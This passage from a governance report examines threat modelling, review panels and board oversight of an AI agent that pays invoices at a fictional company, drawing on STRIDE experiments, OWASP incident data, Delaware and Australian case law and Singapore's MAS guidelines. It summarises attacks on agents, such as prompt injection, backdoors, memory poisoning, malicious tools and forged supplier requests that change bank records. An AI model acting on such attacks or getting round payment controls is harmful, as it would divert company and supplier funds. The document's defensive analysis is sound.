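| Lost replies cause repeat payments (autonomous loops) | Medium: about $15,600 in an hour, mostly refundable | Payment labels, circuit breaker | Low: at most $2,400, mostly refundable |

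Suppose the tests then produce these results:

| Threat | Test evidence | Owner | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged invoice | 300 forged requests changed no records. Clerks phoned the right number for 19 of 20 planted requests | Head of accounts payable | Plant 20 requests a month, and freeze changes of bank details if clerks miss two |
| Wrong payments | Staff noticed test payments after 2 h 40 min and cancelled them all | Finance director | Pay at most $500 an invoice for three months |
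| Copied key | In an unannounced drill, the bank took five hours to block the key | Head of IT security | Cut this to 30 minutes before launch |
| Lost replies | The test bank dropped 100 replies and recorded no duplicates | Head of payments software | Repeat after any change to the payment service |

The clerks' one miss in twenty is weak evidence, because their true miss rate could be as high as about 22%, so the panel shouldn't lower its rating of the forged invoice. The duplicate-payment test is stronger evidence, even though a sample of 100 is also small, because ordinary software applies the same rule each time.

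A condition should name a number and a consequence, for example that all changes of bank details are frozen after two missed requests in a month. A vague condition such as "monitor payments closely" gives nobody a reason to act on a particular day.

Reviewers could reasonably disagree about how to rate the run of wrong payments. The finance director might defend Medium because staff noticed the test payments well within the 24-hour hold, and the agent can pay only confirmed suppliers, most of whom would refund a mistake. A security reviewer might argue for High because the test took place on a Tuesday, and a run over a weekend could go unnoticed for longer. If one began at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looked until 9 a.m. on Monday, the first 39 hours of payments would already have left the hold, a total of $1.56 million at $40,000 an hour. Refunds of that size could take months, and a supplier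 close to bankruptcy might not repay the money at all.

The security reviewer has found a gap in the evidence, which the company could easily address by holding payments for a full working day before releasing them. The panel should still record both opinions in case the longer hold is not enough.

The panel would then limit the agent by removing its record editor, and approve the payments subject to the conditions in the register. The agent can't go live until the bank can block a leaked key within 30 minutes. NIST's *Risk Management Framework* has a senior official decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so that somebody is accountable for it. For this agent, the chief financial officer might make that decision, provided the risk is within the board's risk appetite.

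### When to reopen the review

A new model version should reopen the review because old evidence may not apply to it. Zhao and colleagues replayed the recorded inputs from 99 earlier runs and found that the old model reproduced every run, while a new model reproduced none. A company that buys its model as a service should require notice of updates, since the supplier could change the model without changing its name.

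A team can evaluate some smaller changes using old logs. If a stricter rule would have stopped the agent at a certain step, the log shows everything up to that step. The log must also record when any harm occurred, so the team can tell whether the rule would have prevented it. In one test of such a rule, Zhao and colleagues could show that harm would occur in at most 6.4% of runs when the logs included this timing. Without it, they could only show that harm would occur in at most 15.9% of runs.

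Logs are less useful for testing a rule that refuses an action and lets the agent try something else, because they can't show what the agent would try. Zhao and colleagues restarted the affected runs from saved copies of the system. For two such rules, this led to the same decisions as live testing, with about half the agent calls a comparable live test would have needed.

Changes to the agent's instructions can also affect its behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues told an agent about a rule that could block its actions, it abandoned 181 of 400 runs, more than predicted from the earlier logs.

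Adding a tool or data source requires redrawing the diagram, and widening a permission requires recalculating the worst loss. After an incident, the panel should check whether the threat was in the register and which control failed. An incident at another company that uses the same product should also prompt a check. OWASP also recommends scheduled reviews, which can catch gradual changes such as other systems' growing reliance on the agent.

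Only some changes need the full panel. A security engineer could approve a new currency converter that only reads exchange rates, but the panel should decide whether the agent may pay suppliers in a new country.

### The review record

Someone investigating a loss two years later will want to know what the panel knew and who accepted the risk. NIST's authorisation package contains a summary, the system's security and privacy plan, the assessment reports, and a plan for fixing what remains. For an agent, the record should also include:

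- the versions of the model, instructions and tool descriptions, and the permissions in force
- the diagram and the register, with the reasons for each rating
- the decision rule and the date on which the panel set it
- the test cases and full results, including failures
- any dissent, and the name of the person who accepted each residual risk
- the conditions, proof that the company met them, and the date on which the approval expires

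Dehghantanha and Homayoun also want test reports to include the random seeds and settings, so that others can repeat the tests. They say an agent should never grade itself, and that people should check a sample of 10% to 20% of automatic grades.

### Agents that nobody submitted

Some agents never reach the panel. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, reports on interviews by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some of these organisations apply reviews designed for six-month projects to work that takes days. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop requesting it. AWS benefits from faster approvals because it sells computing services for running agents, but the explanation is plausible.

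Suppose the company discovers that a buyer has been running an agent under her own login to read supplier emails and place orders. The company should remove the agent's ability to place orders the same day, since nobody has assessed that risk. Letting the agent keep drafting orders for her to check may be safer than banning it, if a ban would lead her to hide the next agent she uses. The security team should give the agent its own identity in place of her login, check past orders for damage, and give her a date for a review. If colleagues see that reporting an agent leads to a quick review instead of a reprimand, they are more likely to report theirs.

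The company also needs a faster route for low-risk agents. Markovic describes how the Brazilian bank Bradesco sorts AI projects by asking whether they use personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination of answers has a set risk level and set controls. The accounts-payable company could approve an agent within a day if the agent reads only public information and can't send anything out or change a record. An agent that can make payments would still go to the full panel.

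## How well threat models predict real failures

The accounts-payable register lists four threats. If the agent fails in a way that isn't listed, the panel's ratings and conditions may do nothing to stop it. A company would like to know what share of later failures its threat model lists, but researchers have hardly measured this. Most experiments test whether people can find threats that experts have already identified in the same design.

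### Experiments on ordinary software

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen pointed out in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* that Microsoft routinely used STRIDE on its products but had published no figures on how well it worked. To collect some figures, they had 57 master's students in computer science analyse a system for publishing digital newspapers. Working in small teams, the students drew data-flow diagrams, went through a catalogue of typical threats, and described how each one could occur.

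Ten student teams analysed a version of the system with almost no security controls. On average they reported 21 correct threats and 5 wrong ones, and missed 39, though one team missed only 2 and another missed 52. Four more teams analysed a version with login and access controls, and did slightly worse. Teams that spent longer didn't reliably find more threats. The students also seemed unaware of how much they had missed, so a team's confidence is a poor basis for answering the question "Did we do a good job?"

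Two later experiments used a home monitoring system. In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (2018), some students applied STRIDE to one component at a time and others to pairs of interacting components. Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the comparison with smaller teams in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*.

| Experiment | Students | Threats missed | Reported threats that were wrong |
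|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues | 57 | 64–69% | 19–24% |
| *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* | 110 | 38% (single components), 51% (pairs) | 40% |
| Mbaka and Tuma | 45 | Not measured | 57–60% |

The last row probably overstates how often students misunderstood the system, because Mbaka and Tuma also counted threats with missing descriptions as wrong.

Teams in industry made fewer errors. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) describes a team that used STRIDE to document 27 threats. None were wrong, but about half lacked important detail. A second team, using a variant that concentrates on the most serious risks, documented only 13 threats, but eight were high priority, compared with four of the first team's 27. A later paper with the same title, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, covers two industrial cases and also reports that the variant found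 twice as many high-priority threats. Security expertise had only a small effect.

These results apply only partly to agents. In the student experiments, a "missed" threat was one on the experts' list that the students didn't find, whether or not it would ever have caused harm. Threats outside the list didn't count. The lists were written for ordinary software and didn't include prompt injection.

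People overlook threats even when they have a checklist. This probably carries over to AI agents, and it may be worse with them. In the 2018 experiment, teams did best on data that crossed a trust boundary, but they were unsure where to draw the boundaries. An agent's boundaries are harder to see, for example when its notes contain old text from a supplier. The teams also identified threats from outsiders better than threats from insiders, and a hijacked agent has an insider's access. Mbaka and Tuma's students found few cases of repudiation or elevation of privilege. For the accounts-payable agent, those categories cover the shared service account and the stranger whose email changes a supplier's record.

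A company can compensate by having two groups analyse the agent separately and then combining their lists. If each group finds 36% of the threats, and their misses are independent, together they find

1 − 0.64² ≈ 59%

The real gain would be smaller, because people tend to miss the same things.

### Tests on agents, and threat models written by AI

Few published studies test threat models of agents. One of the closest is *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), which examines the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for payments made through AI agents. The researchers had used MAESTRO to compile a catalogue of 48 threats to the protocol. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to write a STRIDE analysis, five times without giving it MAESTRO's terms or their catalogue. They used a language model to judge how many of the 48 threats a reader could derive from the results, and it found full or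 partial matches for 32 (66.7%).

This result gives some support to the claim that STRIDE alone is not enough for agents. But the researchers compared two lists of threats, and a threat on both lists may never occur. A partial match may also be too vague to help anyone choose the right control. The result also doesn't show how well a human team would have done using STRIDE on the same protocol.

The researchers also considered testing *ASTRIDE* (2025), a platform that automates threat modelling for agents, but found no public materials they could use to reproduce its analyses. *AegisShield* (2025), which presents another AI threat-modelling tool, reviews published case studies from several fields and criticises some for their limited attention to real-world use.

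*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight language models in 52 configurations on an easier task, sorting threats to 5G mobile networks into STRIDE's six categories. Larger models usually did better, but the gains were "neither consistent nor sufficient for reliable threat modelling". Some of the eight were small models adapted to telecommunications or cyber security, so the strongest current models may well do better. A model could also be useful for suggesting threats even if it puts them in the wrong category.

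On this evidence, a company could use an AI tool as one of its two independent analysts, but using the tool's list as the whole threat model would be unwise.

### Threats that researchers have listed but not tested

Baek and colleagues' survey drew on 66 studies to identify 32 families of threat to agents. It examined 22 attack studies in detail, and the table counts how many of these demonstrated each kind of threat, according to the survey's descriptions. Some studies appear in more than one row, and some in none.

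| Threat | Studies out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 8 |
| Backdoors, meaning hidden triggers planted in an agent | 4 |
| Malicious tools and other attacks through MCP | 4 |
| Memory poisoning | 3 |
| Identity spoofing | 1 |
| Privilege escalation | 1 |
| Resource abuse | 1 |
| Theft of an agent's credentials | 0 |
| Manipulation of a person who approves actions | 0 |

Two of the accounts-payable agent's main risks, a stolen bank key and a clerk who approves a bad request, are in the rows with no studies. The lack of studies doesn't mean these risks are unlikely, since attackers stole the Drift tokens from a working product and Microsoft's testers regularly got past human approval. Baek and colleagues stress that the gaps reflect how they selected studies, which leaves out any without public materials.

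Evidence about one design also may not apply to another. Sixteen of the 22 studies tested attacks on single agents, as did ten of the 11 benchmarks in the survey. Among the studies of multi-agent systems, one found that agents arranged in a chain were particularly vulnerable to tampered messages, while another found that chains leaked less private data than most other arrangements. Only seven of the 22 studies tested a defence.

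Researchers also mean different things by a successful attack. Baek and colleagues distinguish a changed answer, a changed plan or action, and a verified change in an outside system. For the accounts-payable agent, these could be writing that it will update a bank account, calling the record editor, and overwriting the record. A register could note which of these someone has demonstrated for each threat.

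### What OWASP's incident data adds

OWASP (2026) used both incident records and a vote to rank the risks in its August list for language-model applications. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that it was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the ranking. The team built software classifiers to sort the incident records by type of risk.

Besides the rise of excessive agency, the largest moves were in unbounded consumption and improper output handling. Unbounded consumption, where excessive use runs up costs or ties up a system, rose from tenth place to sixth. Improper output handling, where software passes on a model's output without checking it, fell from fifth to tenth. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh. Expert judgement still counts for most of the ranking.

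According to Infosecurity Magazine, practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten if ranked by incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Invicti reports that OWASP calls this the "defense effect".

Incident counts are closer to residual risk, which remains after defences are applied, and the vote may be closer to inherent risk, which exists without them. Suppose attackers try injection 10,000 times and defences stop 99% of the attempts, while they try another attack 500 times and nothing stops it. The database would then show 100 injection incidents and 500 of the other kind. Without the injection defences, there would be twenty times as many injection incidents as incidents of the other kind.

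The explanation is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it. A low count could also mean that attackers rarely use injection because other methods are easier. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to compare companies that face similar attacks but have different defences.

Other biases are harder to correct. A company that gives its own agent too many permissions has little reason to report it, and vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in widely used products. Payment fraud that nobody notices leaves no record. But the public can easily spot a chatbot's false statements, which may partly explain why misinformation ranked so much higher in the data than in the vote.

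### Criticisms of the practice

Critics say that a threat model is out of date by the time anyone signs it, and an AI agent's tools and instructions may change every week. Software teams also often neglect their design diagrams. Of 3,295 open-source projects with such diagrams, Hebig and colleagues found that only 26% had ever updated them.

Supporters of threat modelling say it should be continuous, but repeating a full analysis takes a lot of time. The first ten teams in Scandariato and colleagues' study spent an average of 25 hours on fairly small diagrams. Repeating that every week would take 1,300 hours a year. A company can instead have software compare the agent's current tools and permissions with the approved list each day, and have people review only the differences and the attack paths they affect. This won't catch changes in the outside world, such as a new kind of fraud, so the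 company would still need an occasional full review.

Another criticism is that a checklist finds only the threats on it. This is true, and the outside tests of Claude Code that missed Rehberger's attack are an example. Scenario work and red teaming can find threats that no list contains. Scandariato and colleagues cite an experiment by Opdahl and Sindre in which 63 students seemed to find more threats with attack trees than with written stories of misuse. Nobody checked whether the extra threats were correct, so the result only weakly supports freer methods.

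Teams overlook many of the threats on their checklists, so dropping the checklists would make little sense. A checklist can also improve a design even if the team misses many of the threats it lists. Before using STRIDE, four of the teams in Scandariato and colleagues' study had assumed that the newspaper system would have some kind of login. Afterwards, their requirements included hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire, and monitoring of login attempts. This evidence comes from only four teams, with no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time they spent on the system.

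The criticism most specific to agents is that the same input can lead to different actions, so testing can easily miss a rare one. If an agent does something harmful once in 1,000 runs, the chance that 100 independent test runs all look fine is

0.999^100 ≈ 90%

A threat model needs to cover every action an agent could take and limit the harm from each, but it doesn't have to predict which action the agent will choose. OWASP advises building the system so that when the model is fooled, "nothing important breaks". For example, a $10,000 limit in the payment service applies however the model behaves.

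This is the strongest reply of the three, but it assumes the team knows everything the agent can access. It would have failed at PocketOS because of the forgotten token. Limits also do little to prevent harm from permitted actions. If an agent is allowed to email suppliers, capping the number of messages won't stop it from sending one supplier another's prices.

### A study that could settle the matter

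A convincing study would compare threat models with later failures. Companies would give their threat models to outside researchers before launching an agent, so that nobody could add a threat afterwards. For the next year, the researchers would look for failures in logs, audits and bank statements as well as in the companies' own reports. Judges who didn't know which threat modelling method a team had used would then decide whether the team's threat model had included each failure.

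The main result would be the share of failures that the threat models had listed, and the share of financial losses those failures caused. The researchers would also record how many listed threats led to controls, whether those controls worked, and how many hours the analysis took. To find out whether threat modelling reduces losses, they would have to randomly assign AI agents to different kinds of review.

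A threat model can look wrong when it has helped prevent the failure it predicted. If a team foresees a forged invoice and adds a control that blocks it, no loss occurs and the threat looks like a false alarm. Researchers would therefore have to count blocked attempts as well as losses, and replay the attacks on a copy of the agent with the control switched off.

The other difficulty is that few companies have enough comparable agents for a trial. If 5% of agents had a serious failure each year and better threat modelling halved that, a trial would need about 900 agents in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

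In a smaller study, twenty professional teams could each list the threats to the same accounts-payable agent. Researchers would then run the agent for several months in a replica of the company, with lost bank replies, ordinary staff mistakes and people hired to attempt fraud, and check each failure against all twenty lists. They could publish their method before collecting data, as *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) did for an experiment on whether those tools help people judge if a threat is real. That would stop them from choosing a definition of "predicted" to suit the results.

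## What boards are told and what they must decide

A board has to set limits on agents knowing that its reviewers have probably missed some threats. It decides how much the company may lose through agents, makes sure it hears bad news about them, and questions managers about what they report. The review panel judges individual systems, for example by deciding whether the accounts-payable agent may edit supplier records. The board needs to discuss a single agent only when that agent could cost the company more than the board has agreed to risk.

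### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware courts decide what directors owe the company. Shareholders who think a board failed to supervise the company can sue on the company's behalf. Lawyers call these suits Caremark claims, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company.

*Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Matera, 2026) sets out two grounds for a claim that directors failed in their oversight duty. Either they set up no reporting system at all, or they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. In both cases the shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty and were not merely careless. Courts look harder at risks that are critical to the business, as the Delaware Supreme Court did in a 2019 case about a food company's listeria outbreak.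 Even so, few claims get far. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, a claim over Meta in July 2025 was perhaps the first involving a public-company director to reach trial.

The closest precedent for AI agents is a lawsuit over the attack on the software company SolarWinds. Attackers hid malicious code in its updates, which affected up to 18,000 customers. In the two years before the company discovered the attack, the full board never discussed cyber security, and one committee had a single briefing on it. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), the Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that cyber security was "mission critical" for such a company. It dismissed the claim because SolarWinds had at least a minimal reporting system, its directors had not ignored clear warnings, and the company was the victim of a crime. Unless a law requires particular precautions, how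 much to spend on preventing such crimes is a business judgment. The court did not count guidance from the securities regulator and the stock exchange as law.

If a fraudster tricked the accounts-payable agent into paying $120,000, the company's directors would probably not be personally liable under Delaware law. Their risk would be greater if the agent kept paying a supplier under government sanctions, because the company might be breaking the law. Directors who knew about those payments and let them continue could face a serious claim.

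Officers have a similar duty. Laster (2023), in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, ruled that they must watch for red flags in their own area and either deal with them or report them upward. In that case, shareholders accused a head of human resources of ignoring signs of sexual harassment. In the accounts-payable company, the head of IT security, on learning that the bank takes five hours to block a leaked key, would have to address the delay or report it. An officer who failed to do so would be liable only if they had acted in bad faith.

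The latest major ruling came in August 2026, after a door plug blew off a Boeing aircraft in flight. The board had discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The shareholders' complaint had 95 pages of allegations about what the board had read in its regular reports, and treated nearly every update as a red flag. Zurn (2026) dismissed the claim in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, holding that a red flag must make the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. Routine reports on a risk managers are already addressing may just show that the reporting system works.

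In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and Weiden contrast this with a 2025 ruling about Regions Bank. The court let a claim proceed in that case because the directors had allowed illegal practices to continue for a year and a half while they planned how to replace the revenue.

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided an AI oversight claim by May 2026. *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (Meson, 2026) nevertheless calls the decision to build or deploy AI "a Caremark event". That seems too strong, because Caremark claims concern a failure to supervise, and Delaware courts rarely second-guess directors' informed, good-faith decisions.

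Matera's view fits the cases better. He argues that AI leaves the legal standard unchanged, and that directors needn't understand how a model works but must keep checking whether it is reasonable to rely on it. He also identifies evidence that automated monitoring has failed as a newer kind of red flag. If an agent's monitoring software raises fewer alerts each month while suppliers complain more often, the board should ask about the software.

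### A stricter duty in Australia

Australian directors owe a statutory duty of care and diligence, which they can breach without acting in bad faith. The corporate regulator, ASIC, sued the directors and executives of the casino company Star Entertainment under this duty. The Federal Court cleared the non-executive directors but found that the chief executive and the general counsel had breached their duties (HSF Kramer, *The Star decision*, 2026). The accountancy firm KPMG had rated Star's money-laundering risks as high, but the board received only summaries that omitted key findings. In June the court fined the chief executive A$700,000 and the general counsel A$400,000, and disqualified them for six and seven years respectively (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, *ASIC v Bekier*, 2026).

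The directors benefited from a rule, described in Mallesons' *Section 180 in action*, that lets directors rely on managers' information without verifying it until a red flag appears. But the judge, Michael Lee, warned that a board pack's length, even several hundred pages, doesn't excuse a director who misses something in it. He expects boards to control how much they receive. In both Delaware and Australia, an executive who conceals bad news about an agent faces more legal risk than the directors who never hear it.

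### A risk-appetite statement for agents

A statement such as "we have a low appetite for AI risk" doesn't help a review panel, because almost any agent could satisfy it. The accounts-payable company's board could adopt this instead:

> Agents' mistakes that staff can correct may cost up to $50,000 a month in total. The unrecoverable loss that agents could cause must not exceed $250,000 for any one agent or $1 million for all agents together. Agents need a person's approval to change bank details or delete records that have no backup. Managers must suspend an agent that exceeds a limit, unless the board grants an exception with an end date.

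The amounts should depend on what the company can afford to lose. The combined limit matters because one attack may work on several agents that use the same model. Twenty agents with individual limits of $250,000 could together lose $5 million without any of them exceeding its limit.

Such a statement can also settle disputes on the panel, such as whether a weekend of wrong payments is a Medium or a High risk. The company needs the longer hold under either label, because its loss would exceed the $250,000 limit if it failed to recover even a sixth of the $1.56 million at stake.

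The statement doesn't cover every kind of harm. If an agent leaked the prices agreed with each supplier, the company would struggle to quantify the damage. The board would need a separate rule for such data, such as barring agents from sending it outside the company.

### From a technical finding to a board decision

Suppose the security team reports a "shared service account with write access to supplier records". The finding still matters after the panel has removed the agent's record editor, because the account keeps its editing rights. A director who reads that phrase can't tell whether it is urgent, so someone has to work out what it means for the company:

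1. **What could happen?** Anyone with the account's password could redirect suppliers' payments, and the log wouldn't show who did it.
2. **Would an existing control stop it?** The payment service blocks accounts that nobody has confirmed. But suppose it reads the list of confirmed accounts from the supplier records, which the same password can change.
3. **What could it cost?** One busy supplier's payments come to about $120,000 in a month. A thief who redirected ten such suppliers could take $1.2 million before they complained.
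4. **What are the choices?** The company can remove the editing rights today, or wait until it has checked which programs need them at month-end.

The board paper could then read:

> Four programs share a login that can change any supplier's bank details. Someone who stole it could take about $1.2 million in a month, nearly five times our limit. We can remove its editing rights today, which might delay the monthly accounts by two days. We prefer to wait until 5 January and are asking for an exception until then. The finance director is responsible.

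Most directors would probably refuse, since two days' delay costs far less than $1.2 million. The paper should also mention that the figure assumes ten suppliers. A thief who changed every record could divert everything the agent pays, about $480,000 a day, though staff would probably notice sooner.

### Five measures and how they can mislead

Between such decisions, a board could track a few measures for all the company's agents.

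| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Share of agents with a named owner | It leaves out agents that nobody has registered, and the owner may have left the company |
| Irreversible actions without a person's approval | A manager can lower the count by reclassifying actions as reversible |
| Longest tested stopping time | The clock may start when someone presses the switch, after most of the damage |
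| Largest loss an agent could cause before someone stops it | It depends on a guess about how soon staff would notice |
| Review conditions past their deadline | Managers can postpone the deadline, so the report should also give the original date |

A figure can get worse because the company has learned more about its agents. If 38 of 40 registered agents have owners, the share with owners is 95%. If the security team then finds ten more agents, none with owners, the share falls to 76%. A board that criticises every fall will discourage people from looking for more agents.

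The second measure would start at about 7,500 a month, the number of payments the accounts-payable agent makes without approval. Once the company introduced the 24-hour hold, a manager could call every payment reversible and report zero. The board should ask how many payments staff cancelled during the hold, and how many errors they found after it ended.

Approval figures need a similar check, so the board should also see how many planted bad requests the clerks caught.

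### What directors and executives report

IBM surveyed more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East. Gibson (2026), in *AI agents are testing corporate governance*, reports that eight in ten said an AI-related incident had reached their "board or C-suite" in the past year. These incidents could include data exposures and poor automated decisions as well as agent failures, and some may have reached only top managers, not the board. Only 35% of respondents were running agents in production at the time of the survey, so at least 45% must have reported an incident while having no agents in production.

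The answers about responsibility are more useful. In the survey, 98% of executives said their company had assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, but only 37% had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of the financial risk from gaps in AI governance. When governance lagged behind deployment, 56% continued deploying within agreed risk limits, which are hard to apply without an estimate of the exposure. IBM sells AI governance software and benefits if executives worry about such gaps, but the contrast between these answers is harder to attribute to its interests than the headline figure is.

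Two surveys give different figures for how often boards discuss AI, but both may be right because they measure different things. The *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* from NACD, the American directors' association, found that over 62% of respondents set aside time for the full board to discuss AI. Content Engine's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* reports a later survey by the consultancy Protiviti and BoardProspects, which recruits directors. A board that discusses AI once a year would count towards the 62% but not the 26%.

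Another survey, Corporate Board Member's *What Directors Think 2026* (2026), covered more than 200 directors of American public companies. The magazine sponsored it with the Diligent Institute, whose parent company sells board software. In the survey, 53% of directors said they don't often receive real-time data between meetings, and 58% wanted fewer presentations and more time for strategy. A short alert when an agent exceeds a limit would address both concerns better than a longer quarterly report.

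Executives have mixed opinions of their boards. PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026), a survey of 523 executives conducted with the research group The Conference Board, found that 41% rated their board excellent or good, the highest figure since at least 2021. OnBoard (2026), which sells board software, found that 63% of boards had no formal policy on directors' own use of AI. That figure does not cover boards' oversight of agents.

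### Guidance from directors' associations

Much of the associations' recent advice also concerns directors' own use of AI. *AI in the boardroom* (2026), from New Zealand's Institute of Directors, says that AI can support a board's work but that directors remain accountable. *AI and board reporting*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), addresses overlong board packs. It quotes Lee's complaint that a modest bundle of papers has become "an electronic publishing project", with summaries on top of summaries.

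An AI tool could shorten the board pack, but it would also add another summary that could omit a warning. Lee said directors should read the material themselves and use AI only under a formal board policy. This is especially sensible for reports about agents, because the summarising tool may have the same weaknesses as the agent described in the report.

Law firms give more specific advice on oversight. Yim and colleagues recommend that a board assign each key risk to a committee, consider a fixed schedule for reports, and keep a record of its discussions. They also tell managers not to play down wrongdoing. The audit or risk committee could oversee agents, with a report each quarter and an immediate one when an agent exceeds a limit.

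### Whether directors need technical knowledge

Some people argue that a board can oversee agents without technical knowledge. The argument has four premises:

1. The board sets limits and questions managers, but doesn't judge designs.
2. Directors can express the limits in familiar terms, such as money and time.
3. Managers will translate technical findings into those terms accurately.
4. Directors will notice when a translation is wrong.

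The law in both jurisdictions supports the first premise. Matera says that directors do not need to understand a model's mechanics, and Lee said that non-executives do not need to get involved in operations. The sample risk-appetite statement largely supports the second premise, except for harms such as leaked prices.

The third premise failed at Star, where managers had the KPMG reports but passed on summaries that left out the worst findings. Managers may also make honest mistakes when they translate technical findings for the board. One might report that an agent "resists 99% of attacks" without realising that a fraudster can try 400 times.

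The argument then depends on the fourth premise, which is the weakest. To question the 99% figure, a director would have to know that attackers can repeat and adapt their attempts. This is technical knowledge, though a director could learn it in an hour's briefing. Star's directors avoided liability partly because nobody had told them what was wrong, but that did not protect the company.

The claim is therefore reasonable for most individual directors but not for a whole board. At least one person in the room, such as a director or an outside adviser, should be able to challenge the managers' account. The head of security should also be able to speak to the board without the agent's sponsor present. Tech Edition's *Asia's boards place AI and digital transformation at the top* reports a survey of Asian boards in which only 28% of organisations had appointed directors with AI expertise.

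Expertise on a board doesn't guarantee good results. Boeing's safety committee was made up of independent directors with extensive experience in fields such as engineering and aviation, yet one of the company's aircraft left the factory without the four bolts meant to hold its door plug.

### When colours replace judgments

Many board reports rate risks red, amber or green. The forged-invoice threat, which the panel rated Medium after only a small test of the clerks, becomes an amber square. If the report then combines forty agents into one chart, it may say only "no red risks" and not mention the accounts-payable agent.

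Something similar happened at Star, though without any colours. According to Mondaq's *Star decision key learnings for the employment and safety context*, board papers largely described a working compliance programme while serious problems went unreported. The board also heard that managers had agreed actions on each of KPMG's recommendations, which sounds reassuring even if none of those actions has been taken.

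Directors still need a way to decide what to read first, and replacing the colours with the full register would only lengthen the pack. It would be better to add one line to each rating above green, giving the possible loss, the weakest evidence and any disagreement. For the forged invoice, it could read: "Amber: we could lose about $120,000 a month. Clerks missed one of 20 test requests, so the true miss rate could be above 20%."

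Managers may worry that such frankness will give shareholders evidence for a lawsuit. The Boeing ruling should ease that fear in Delaware, because Zurn refused to treat detailed reporting as evidence of disloyalty. The directors in the Regions Bank case got into trouble because they knew about illegal practices and let them continue. A board that receives a frank report about an agent should therefore record what it decided and check by the agreed date that managers have carried it out.

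## What regulators expect and how they use the reviews

Regulators and courts may later read what a company wrote about its agent, including the risk register and the board papers. How much they can demand depends on the kind of rule. Breaking a binding law can lead to a fine or other penalty. A supervisory expectation describes what a regulator wants from the firms it supervises. Falling short isn't an offence, but the regulator may rate the firm as riskier and inspect it more closely. There is no direct penalty for ignoring voluntary guidance, such as the six agencies' joint guidance of May 2026, but a court may still consult it to decide what a careful company would have done.

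Most of these rules don't mention agents. They cover general questions, such as which suppliers a firm depends on or how long a service could be down, and a threat model of the agent often contains the answers.

### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution in the country and to every form of AI, including agents. The guidelines set out supervisory expectations, although Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, an entry in a database of technology rules, describes them as "requirements". MAS issues its binding rules as notices.

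Institutions can phase the guidelines in, meeting Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026). Sections 3 and 4 cover oversight and risk management systems. Sections 5 and 6 cover life-cycle controls and the "capabilities and capacity needed for the use of AI", a phrase from MAS's press release on the draft, which Mondo Visione republished as *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025).

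The fictional accounts-payable company isn't a financial institution, but if an insurer in Singapore ran the same agent under the same limits, its threat model and review record would already cover most of what MAS asks about. The table's rows on inventory, materiality and life-cycle controls follow the November 2025 draft.

| Subject | What MAS asks for | Where the insurer could find it |
|---|---|---|
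| Board accountability | Clear accountabilities and a clear risk appetite | The named owner of each risk, and the board's $250,000 limit per agent |
| Inventory | An accurate, up-to-date list of all AI uses | The registry of agents and credentials, and the list of tools |
| Materiality | A rating based on impact, complexity and reliance | The blast radius, the attack paths, and how many invoices clerks could handle without the agent |
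| Life-cycle controls | Controls from selection and testing to monitoring | The attack tests, the off-switch test, and the list of changes that reopen the review |
| Third-party AI | Accountability for AI that suppliers develop, operate or provide | Suppliers' systems on the diagram, and the tokens that suppliers hold |

Reliance, or how much the institution depends on the AI, is the easiest part of the materiality rating to get wrong because it can grow unnoticed. In the agent's first month, the insurer's clerks could process all 400 invoices a day themselves if it failed. Two years later, half of those clerks may have left, so a failure that would have meant a busy afternoon at the start could delay payments for weeks.

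CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions are accountable for AI used in delivered services even if a third party runs it. The draft also suggested "compensatory testing" where a supplier discloses too little. For example, an insurer that can't find out how a supplier trained its model can still test its own agent by sending it 300 forged invoices and counting the records it changes.

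### Industry's objections to the draft

The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade body with about 150 member firms, supported the draft's general approach but objected in detail to much of how MAS proposed to apply it (ASIFMA, 2026).

Most of ASIFMA's members didn't want complexity to count as a main measure of risk. They argued that a simple model that decides something important for clients can be dangerous, while a complex internal tool may be harmless, and that a measure that labels every agent "complex" can't separate risky agents from safe ones. This is largely right. An agent that summarises public news and an agent that pays invoices could use the same model but have very different blast radii. Complexity does affect how far a company can trust its test results, though, because a complicated system has more ways to fail that nobody tested. ASIFMA's suggestion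 to keep it as a secondary factor is therefore reasonable.

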